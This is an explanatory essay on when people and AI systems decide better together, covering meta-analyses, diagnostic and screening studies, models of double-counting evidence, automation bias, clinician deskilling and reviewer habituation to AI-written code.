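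Results also varied a great deal between experiments. For synergy, an estimated 97.7% of the variation (the I² statistic) reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so a bank can't predict from the average of −0.23 what will happen in its own loan office. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro advises companies to run the experiment themselves with all three arms, because they tend to overrate the systems they already have.

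A referee raised a different objection to an early draft, in a review published in *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that hospitals and courts often keep people involved for fear of rare and terrible errors, which a comparison of average scores misses. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. The referee is right about averages, which the published version still relies on. But the referee gave no evidence that people catch the rare errors, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence, is some reason to doubt that they do.

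### Newer machines, much the same average

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the machines in those experiments were classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, and that the experiments predate today's leading language models. A person can argue with a language model, ask it to make the opposite case, or give it a fact it lacked, so one might expect better teamwork.

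So far the averages don't support this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, self-updating successor to the 2024 meta-analysis from the same research group, covered 1,955 effect sizes by October 2026. People with AI still did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but still worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure was −0.23 in the 2024 meta-analysis, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that there may have been no real decline.

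Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone. For the rest, researchers compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so the results can show whether the AI helped the person but not whether the person improved on the AI. A company that tests a new AI assistant this way will usually find that it helps, but won't learn whether the AI could have done as well without the employee.

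*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses all 74 papers behind the 2024 result and offers a more hopeful reading of the experiments. Most of them overlooked features that would help participants learn, such as telling them whether their answers had been right. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when to trust the machine. Synergy was somewhat higher in the studies that did give feedback, though the re-analysis describes this finding as tentative, and those studies may have differed in other ways. Real work doesn't always provide feedback either. A loan officer eventually learns which of her borrowers defaulted, but not which of the applicants she refused would have paid.

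### Doctors against a simulated panel

The most striking recent results come from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents play a panel of physicians and challenge one another's conclusions. The study used a benchmark described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The human or AI being evaluated starts with a short description of a patient, chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and then commits to a diagnosis. This is closer to a doctor's work than older exam questions, which give all the facts at the start.

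Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians were right in 36.1% of cases with reference materials and 22% without them, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). On 325 more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system's tests also cost an estimated third to half as much as the physicians' tests.

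The physicians had a harder task than they would in a hospital. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that they worked alone, whereas specialists or whole teams normally handle cases like the 304. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the exchanges were in writing, and that when a patient's file lacked an answer, the software could generate a plausible one. The emergency cases all had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, which real emergencies often lack. Clinicians who checked 71 of the official diagnoses corrected 13 of them. These problems make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but it would take many of them to explain all 47 points.

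OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with only a short prompt, according to UA.News. The elaborate panel added about four percentage points, so it wasn't the main cause either. It also cut the estimated cost per case by roughly $3,000, from $8,400. The panel helped weaker models far more.

The study tested physicians alone, physicians with reference materials, and MAI-DxO alone, but not physicians working with MAI-DxO. The jump from 22% to 36.1% with reference materials suggests that doctors can make use of help. Based on Vaccaro and colleagues' results, one would guess that doctors with MAI-DxO would score well above 36% and below 83%. The study didn't measure this, though a hospital choosing between the advising and deciding designs would want that number more than either of the others. Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will let consenting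 patients use the system alongside their usual care and compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. That addresses the worry about simulations, but the study still seems to compare doctors with the system rather than test how well they work together.

Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI reasoning model on records of real emergency patients. They graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission to a ward. The model matched doctors and often beat them, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), so the machine's advantage evidently isn't limited to journal puzzles.

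### Mammograms and forecasts

A Swedish trial tested radiologists working with AI to screen real patients for breast cancer. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported it in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the ordinary procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, software estimated the risk of cancer and sent each mammogram to one radiologist, or to two if the risk looked high. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

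Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results, reported by the medical news site ecancer in January 2026, had already shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Screening can detect slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so a drop in cancers between screenings would be better evidence that the additional detections helped the women.

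This is the best evidence here that a working combination can beat current practice, and the combination is a hybrid of automation and augmentation. The software made the judgement of how many radiologists should look at each mammogram by itself, while radiologists decided whether to call the woman back, with the software's marks to help them. The effects of the sorting and the marking can't be separated in this trial. It compared assisted with unaided radiologists but had no arm in which the software read the mammograms alone, so it shows a gain over unaided radiologists but not whether the combination also beats the software alone, as synergy would require. The Swedish clinics treated the stages of the work differently, roughly as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had recommended in 2000.

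Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison because nobody can look up the answers in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting competition website, scores people and AI programs on the same questions. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, which no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) separately compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals had led by about 20 points in spring 2025, but this time they led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

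Neither contest tested forecasters assisted by bots. The tie makes this omission more frustrating than it was with the diagnoses, because two equally good forecasters who make different mistakes might gain from working together. Metaculus could get a first hint by averaging the professionals' forecasts with the bots' and scoring the result. But that would test a formula for pooling forecasts, not whether a person thinks better with a bot's help.

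### What accuracy leaves out

All of these studies need a known correct answer to judge decisions against, such as whether a parolee reoffended, a review was fake, or an event happened. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the aspects of performance that researchers chose to measure, which in decision tasks mostly means accuracy.

A screening programme that calls back more women will find more cancers and frighten more healthy people, and nobody can tell from the mammograms how many needless recalls are worth accepting to find one cancer early. A more accurate estimate of the baker's risk may not settle whether to lend to him, since the bank and the credit union disagree about the value of a local shop. The scores in these studies measure the quality of the predictions, and take account of the payoffs only if somebody settled those beforehand and built them into the answers counted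 as correct.

Grove and Meehl, who distrusted clinicians' intuitions, give an example that shows the difference between predicting and deciding, though they used it to make another point. A patient with a painful illness asks her doctor how often an operation works and how many people die of it. They thought she should be annoyed if the doctor protested that she is a unique individual and not a statistic. They were right that she needs the numbers, and a formula will probably supply better ones than the doctor can. But if five patients in a hundred die, she may decide that she would rather live with the pain, and no later event could show that she decided wrongly.

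## When does a combination beat both of its parts?

A person and a machine can be more accurate together than either is alone only if they make different mistakes and the final decision usually follows whichever of them is right. Counting cases shows how often it has to do so. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) records, for each case, whether the person was right before seeing the machine's answer, whether the machine was right, and whether the final decision was right. The eight possible combinations are called reliance patterns.

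Suppose a loan officer and a scoring model each sort 100 old applications into good and bad risks. Both classify 68 correctly, only the officer is right on another 8, only the model is right on another 17, and both are wrong on the remaining 7. Alone, the officer gets 76 right and the model 85. Assume for now that the team keeps every answer on which the two agree. Its score then depends only on the 25 applications on which they disagree, as in Grove and Meehl's arithmetic.

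Say the final decision keeps 6 of the officer's 8 good answers and 14 of the model's 17. The team scores 68 + 6 + 14 = 88, which beats both. Compared with accepting everything the model produced, the officer gained a case whenever she overruled it correctly and lost one whenever she overruled it wrongly. Compared with her working alone, the team gained a case whenever the model corrected her and lost one whenever it talked her out of a right answer:

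team − model = right overrides − wrong overrides = 6 − 3 = 3

team − officer = right corrections − wrong corrections = 14 − 2 = 12

Synergy requires both differences to be positive. If the officer still keeps 6 of her 8 good answers but accepts only 10 of the model's 17, she overrides the model correctly 6 times and wrongly 7 times, so the team scores 84, one fewer than the model alone.

The second officer behaves quite sensibly by a common standard, appropriate reliance. When the model is right and she is wrong, she follows it 10 times out of 17, and when she is right and it is wrong, she keeps her own answer 6 times out of 8. The team still does worse than the model alone because the model is right in most of their disagreements, and when that imbalance is large, handling both kinds of disagreement well is not enough to beat the model.

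When the machine is more accurate than the person, as it is here, the combination only has to beat the machine, since it then beats the person too. To do that, more than half of the person's overrides have to be right. The officer is right in 8 of her 25 disagreements with the model, so if she overruled it at random in those cases, she would be right 32% of the time. She therefore needs a fair amount of skill in choosing when to overrule it. If a better model left her right in only 4 of 25 disagreements, random overrides would be right 16% of the time, and she would need much more skill.

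### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and his co-authors applied these counts to seven datasets from studies of doctors. The doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then made a final decision. Two of the studies used a real machine and the other five used a simulated one. Synergy appeared in three of the seven.

| Task | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Together | Right and wrong overrides |
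|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 and 238 |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECGs | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 and 102 |
| Gut bleeding on video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 and 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 and 350 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 and 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 and 345 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 and 251 |

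The doctors were better than the machine in all three studies with synergy and worse in the other four. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her colleagues found the same pattern. The last column shows how it arises. In the four studies without synergy, wrong overrides outnumbered right ones, though by only 14 for the small-bowel lesions.

The X-ray study had the largest gain, even though its doctors broke the rule about leaving agreed answers alone. Their final decision was wrong in 16 cases where they and the machine had both been right, and right in 10 where both had been wrong, a net loss of 6. To beat both of its parts despite such a loss, a combination needs right overrides to outnumber wrong overrides, and right corrections to outnumber wrong corrections, each by more than the loss. Here the margins were 36 and 33. But the study used only 12 images, and the nine-point gain may not hold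 in a larger study.

Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine makes people less willing to correct it. The trap may well exist, but in their own data doctors often overruled the machine, and were wrong too often when they did. Across the four studies, they kept their first answer in between 68% and 87% of the disagreements. With the knee scans, they accepted the machine's answer in only 46 of the 284 cases where it was right and they were wrong. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's may have made them reluctant to change it.

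Better evidence of erosion comes from a hospital system that introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms that the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have stopped rejecting correct flags or stopped rejecting false ones, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. To find out, a hospital would have to establish the true diagnosis in a sample of the disputed scans and count how often the radiologists were right.

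### Counting the same evidence twice

The counts show whether a team achieved synergy, but not why its members chose badly. One explanation is that people misjudge how much a machine's answer adds to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake mathematically.

They start from the value of information. A signal, such as a test result or a machine's forecast, is worth the amount by which it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if she used it perfectly. For someone who already has information H, the machine's signal A has a marginal value:

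v(A | H) = v(A and H together) − v(H)

The value a machine's signal adds to an expert's judgement can be very different from its value on its own. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and a machine each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. Considered alone, a flag from either means the patient has only a 6.5% chance of being ill, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag her, and they drew on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But a very accurate machine that reads the same X-ray as an expert, in much the same way, may add almost nothing to what the expert already knows, so a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily make a machine a better assistant.

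People don't use signals perfectly, so the model subtracts a behavioural penalty, the extra loss that results from the person's mistakes in combining the two signals:

gain from assistance = v(A | H) − behavioural penalty

If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person would decide better without the machine. A perfectly rational person could never be in that position, since she could always ignore the advice.

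Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Suppose the loan officer has to estimate a bakery's takings for next year. She reads its accounts, notices a bad spring, and lowers her estimate. Then she sees the model's low forecast and lowers her estimate again, although that forecast is low largely because of the same bad spring. The overlap, λ (lambda), is the fraction of the model's clues that the person already has.

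The rest of the model needs a measure of how good each source is. Precision, written τ (tau), is one divided by the variance of the errors, so a higher τ means a better estimate. Let τ₀ be the precision of what anybody would know beforehand, such as how bakeries usually do, τ_H that of the officer's information, and τ_A that of the machine's. The expected squared errors are then:

person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

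machine alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with machine: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The term 1/T is the error the officer would have if the two sources were independent, as she believes. The other term is the extra error caused by overlap, partly because shared clues add nothing new and partly because she counts them twice.

What happens as the machine improves depends on the overlap. If λ is below one half, most of the machine's clues are new to the person, and even a weak machine helps her in spite of the double counting. The assisted person does best until the machine's precision passes an automation threshold, after which the machine does better alone:

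τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ

At middling overlap, a weak machine does harm. It tells the person little that is new, and she pays for the double counting. She is better off without it until its precision reaches an augmentation threshold:

τ_aug = (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

The pair beats both of its members between the two thresholds, and the machine alone is best above τ_auto. More overlap raises τ_aug and lowers τ_auto, which narrows the range where the pair is best. This range vanishes when λ reaches ½ + τ_H / 2(τ₀ + τ_H). At any higher overlap, the assisted person is never the best choice, so the person should decide alone until the machine alone is better.

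In this example of moderate overlap, calculated from these formulas, τ₀ and τ_H both equal 1 and λ equals two thirds. The last column is for an officer who makes perfect use of the machine.

| Machine's precision | Officer alone | Machine alone | Officer with machine, counting twice | Officer with machine, no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
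| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weakest machine makes the officer slightly worse. With the middle one, the pair does better than either alone. The strongest should work alone unless the officer stops double counting, because even a perfect officer could cut its error only from 0.417 to 0.415, while the penalty for double counting has grown from 0.024 to 0.041. Amin and colleagues therefore conclude that automation will eventually do better than the combination if machines keep improving and people's use of them does not. Training people, or designing screens that separate what is new in the machine's advice from what the person already knows, would postpone the point at which automation does better.

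Their model doesn't quite support their claim that automation is inevitable under these conditions. In the model, the machine can use only the clues it has access to, so it may run out of them before it reaches the threshold if the best evidence is in a conversation that nobody records. Developers could also train it to predict what people miss rather than what they already know, as Amin and colleagues recommend, which would lower the overlap. Nobody has yet measured λ across different kinds of work, so a bank can't look up which regime its loan office is in.

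### 227 radiologists

The most thorough test of these ideas is the chest X-ray experiment that Autor and Manyika used as their main example. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read the records of 324 patients from Stanford's hospitals. They always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the predictions of the program CheXpert, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which CheXpert never saw.

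Most of the radiologists read 60 patients, 15 in each condition. Agarwal and his co-authors had 33 others read all 60 of their patients in all four conditions, to see how the same person's opinion of the same patient changed. They left at least two weeks between readings so that the radiologists would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read 50 patients without the program and then again with it. For each patient and disease, the study measured correctness against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. That consensus could be wrong, but the results held under several other ways of constructing the standard.

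CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists (Autor and Manyika put it at two thirds). It scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. A statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88, so there was something to gain from combining them. When the radiologists could see the program's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to them. Yet on average the radiologists were no more accurate with the program, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' consensus.

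Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The program improved radiologists' judgements when it was confident that a disease was absent, and worsened them when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure without it, but worsened the judgements of those who were already confident that the disease was absent. On average across their cases, 48% of the radiologists improved.

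To find out what they were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' reported probabilities:

log-odds with the program = b × (evidence from the program) + d × (log-odds without the program)

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up. A person who made no mistakes would have b and d both equal to 1, provided she counted as evidence only what the program added to her own reading. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the program's reading as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. They therefore gave the program too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, and also ignored the overlap between the two readings. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people use AI recommendations,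 also found automation neglect.

Only the second mistake explains why the program did harm. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough, whereas one who ignores overlap can adjust it in the wrong direction. Suppose that one patient in ten has a condition, and the program gives a particular patient a 30% chance of it. On its own, that is a reason for concern. But if the radiologist has looked at the same shadow and put the chance at 60%, the program's lower estimate should probably reassure her. If she treats it as fresh evidence of disease, she will raise her own estimate when she should lower it. The researchers estimate that the program's prediction pointed the wrong way in 22.5% of assessments, and in those the radiologists did worse with it.

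The two mistakes may partly offset each other, since a radiologist who gives the program little weight also does less double counting. If so, just urging radiologists to trust the program more could backfire. Teaching them to recognize when its prediction adds information they don't already have would be safer, though the experiment didn't test such training.

CheXpert is an image classifier from 2019, so these numbers are weak evidence of how accurate a current system would be, but more useful as evidence about people. A newer program that also read the clinical history would be more accurate, but it would share more of the radiologist's evidence, which makes successful teamwork harder in the model of Amin and colleagues.

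### Dividing the cases instead

If people are this bad at combining their evidence with a machine's, it may be better not to ask them to. Under deferral, a system decides some cases itself and hands the others to a person, who decides them in the usual way. Each case has only one judge, so nobody has to weigh two opinions.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 loan applications come with handwritten accounts, which the model reads poorly. The officer gets 16 of these right and the model gets 11. On the other 80, the officer gets 60 right and the model gets 74. Their totals are still 76 and 85, but if the system sends her the handwritten ones and the model decides the rest, they get 16 + 74 = 90 right. That is better than the 88 they achieved by discussing every case, and it takes a fifth of her time.

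Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best such division for their radiologists, using the program's prediction to decide who should read each X-ray. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy patch on the lung, the program should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on more of the cases where the program is uncertain, up to about half of all X-rays. They should read most of these without seeing the program's prediction. Radiologists who made no mistakes in combining the evidence would work with the program far more often.

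This result is awkward for anyone who favours augmentation. The arrangement automates some judgements and leaves the rest to unaided people, so hardly anyone uses a machine to improve their own judgement. The result also depends on radiologists behaving in the new system as they did in the experiment. Radiologists who know they get only the hard cases may read them differently, and Agarwal and colleagues left open whether they would.

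Deferral needs records of how both the person and the machine did on the same kinds of case, and a theorem shows why it is hard to do without them. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers people and machines that give well-calibrated probabilities, so that of all the applicants to whom a loan officer gives a 90% chance of repaying, 90% do repay. A bank might combine the officer's probability with the model's by averaging them, or by following whichever is more confident. The paper proves that, with one small exception, a fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no must always follow the same party if it is to guarantee results at least as good as those of the less accurate of the two.

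Averaging two well-calibrated forecasts can produce worse decisions than using either one alone. Suppose 41 shopkeepers apply for loans: 36 florists who will repay, 4 bakers who will default, and a butcher who will repay. The loan officer can't distinguish the florists from the bakers, so she gives all 40 of them a 90% chance of repaying. The model can't distinguish the bakers from the butcher, so it gives those five a 20% chance. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each is certain, correctly, about the remaining applicants. The average for the bakers is 55%, so a bank that lends whenever the chance of repayment is above 50% lends to all four, although the model alone would have rejected them. Now add another 41 applicants for whom the officer's and the model's forecasts are swapped. Of the 82 applicants, the officer and the model would each get 77 right alone, but their average gets only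 74 right.

The proof constructs a counterexample like this for every rule that sometimes follows one party and sometimes the other. The bank can use calibration to judge how far to trust the officer's 90% across all the applicants who receive it, but not how far to trust it when the model has given the same applicant 20%.

The exception is when one party makes the decisions and the other overrides it only when completely certain. This can't make the result worse, because a calibrated forecaster who is certain is always right. This is the broken-leg case, and it supports much the same advice that Grove and Meehl gave. Being 95% confident is not enough, because the cases where the two parties disagree may be the same ones where the confident party is wrong.

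Averaging still works well in many real settings, because the theorem is only about guarantees. The theorem applies to yes-or-no answers scored by the number correct. Under squared error, averaging is never worse than the less accurate party. A person who looks at the case itself also has more information than two probabilities. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the result. One is for the forecasters' errors to be independent, as in the classic argument that a jury is wiser than a juror, but nobody can ensure that when a person and a machine read the same file. The other is to learn from past cases which of them to trust and when. To do this, a bank would need to record the officer's own answer, the model's answer and the eventual outcome for every loan, not just the final decision.

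A design from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems uses that kind of learning and keeps a person in every decision. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire, choosing at each step which burning patch to tackle. An AI agent scored the options, the system blocked those that fell too far below the best, and the player chose from the rest. The researchers tested stricter and looser limits on players to find how much freedom produced the best results. Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it, and over 2% better than the AI agent, which was far better than unaided players.

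Here the combination beat both of its parts even though the AI was stronger than the human, which the clinical studies never achieved. The players didn't need to know when to trust the AI, because they couldn't choose the options it had excluded. The drawback is that the AI makes most of the judgement before the player sees the screen, and a player who notices a good reason to choose a blocked patch can't choose it. An override button would allow this, but it would also bring back the problem of people overruling the AI when it is right.

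### Better than both, but good enough?

All of this treats beating both parts as the goal, but Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that it shouldn't be the only test. The standard is relative, so an unskilled person and a poor machine can meet it by doing slightly less badly together than either does alone. It also leaves out the size of the gain and how much time, training and attention the gain takes. And it can be checked only once the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to accept the advice in front of her.

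They propose to treat synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside evidence that it suits the task, that it still works when the software changes, and that somebody monitors its errors. They consider synergy neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If a machine never made a mistake, no team could beat it, but a person who accepted all its answers would be using a perfectly reliable method. This seems right, and it makes the poor results for synergy less alarming. A hospital whose doctors improve from 73% to 78% with a machine has helped its patients, even if the machine alone would have reached 83%. Whether the hospital should let the machine work alone is a separate question, which depends partly on factors nobody has measured.

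A combination can also improve average accuracy while harming a particular group. Suppose the loan team's 88 right answers consist of 75 out of 80 for established shops and 13 out of 20 for new ones, while the model alone gets 70 and 15 right, for a total of 85. The team has achieved synergy by three applications in a hundred, but the model alone would have been more accurate for new shops.

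## Does having the final say mean exercising judgement?

In the version of the bank where the algorithm advises, the loan officer has the final say on every application. But if she clicks "agree" without forming her own view, the bank has automated its lending. The bank's records would look the same if she had read every file and agreed.

When human review fails, the cause is often automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence. An officer who accepts a wrong score when nothing in the file contradicts it is unlucky rather than biased. The bias can also cause omissions, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

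People don't always defer to machines. The radiologists who worked with CheXpert gave its predictions too little weight. But they were in an experiment, with a limited number of cases and no patients waiting. In everyday hospital work, radiologists rejected fewer of the embolism software's flags as time went on. Some of that change may have been justified, but it suggests that deference grows with routine. People in an ordinary office also have other reasons to defer.

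### How advice becomes a decision

One reason is that checking a recommendation properly requires the officer to read the accounts, which takes about as long as deciding without the model. The model saves her time mainly on the files she doesn't check. If the bank bought it so that she could handle twice as many applications, the bank has already more or less decided that she will accept most scores without checking them.

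Overruling the model is also riskier for her than agreeing with it. If she lends against its advice and the baker defaults, she can be blamed for the loss, but if she refuses him on its advice, nobody will ever know whether he would have repaid. So even when she thinks he will very probably repay, she has a good personal reason to turn him down.

Good models make errors too rarely to keep anyone alert. If the officer handles 50 files a day and the model makes a serious mistake in one file out of a thousand, she will see about one serious mistake a month. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem in chemical plants and cockpits. It cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when it fails. Some plants made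 operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge had a more basic objection to asking people to monitor automatic systems. A company installs a system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. He can't follow the computer's calculations as they happen, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is odd to rely on that judgement to check the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is too strong when the person has information the machine lacks, such as that the bakery burned down last night, but it fits better when both have the same file and the machine assesses it more accurately.

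### Skills that nobody uses

The person who takes over from a failed machine also needs to be able to do the job. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. She worried most about the next generation, because the operators of automated plants in 1983 had learned by running the process by hand, and their successors would never have that chance. Her final irony was that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

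For four decades the best evidence for this came from industry and aviation. Then a study of colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera, seemed to show the same thing in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at four Polish clinics that introduced software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

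| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is large for a measure that predicts how many patients later develop cancer, and the 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. After the software arrived, detection was about three points higher on days with AI (bottom row) than on days without it. It was also about three points lower than the doctors' own earlier rate, although that difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials of such software usually make the first comparison. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, those trials exaggerate its benefit, and so might any study that measures a gain over unaided people who have got used to help.

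The study was observational, however, and the clinics' workload rose over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and his co-authors had no record of how long each inspection took. The clinics with the highest detection rates in the first three months had the biggest falls, which is what one would expect if those high rates had been luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. The main result remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment couldn't account for the workload.

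Even if the software was the cause, the doctors may just have paid less attention, as Budzyń and colleagues suspected. Their paper cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word, since it would be strange for doctors to forget in three months what they had practised for decades.

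van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a reply published under the same title, distinguished automation bias, a failure of judgement in the moment, from what they called skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and put their effort elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less time scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software fails or misleads them, for instance by scheduling regular work with it switched off and by recording performance with and without it separately. The Polish team answered that its study was meant to generate a hypothesis and that trials should now test it.

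In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published one such trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
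|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results did not change when the software was introduced or when it was removed. The less experienced doctors found more while they had it, then returned to about their starting level, once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients. This doesn't quite contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have been waiting for a prompt that never came, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their trial has weaknesses. Less experienced doctors improve with practice over two years anyway, which could hide some loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

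Neither study tests Bainbridge's worry about people who never learned without the machine, since even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by comparing doctors who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained without it. Those who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations. This goes against Bainbridge's prediction, but with only six doctors it is little more than an anecdote. There is decent evidence in colonoscopy that AI can make people less attentive while they are using it, but not much yet that it destroys their skill.

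### Approving what an agent does

Programmers now face Bainbridge's monitoring problem at much higher speed, because AI agents write code and ask people to approve it. In open-source projects, human reviewers approve an agent's proposed change, comment on it or ask for corrections. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such changes during seven months of 2025. They approved 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

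Yu and colleagues think that the reviewers got into the habit of approving. But the agents received updates during the period, and good code deserves more approvals and fewer comments, so the reviewers may have been responding sensibly to better code. The researchers did not measure code quality. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which suggests that better code isn't the whole explanation, but this evidence is fairly weak because each reviewer gains experience as time passes.

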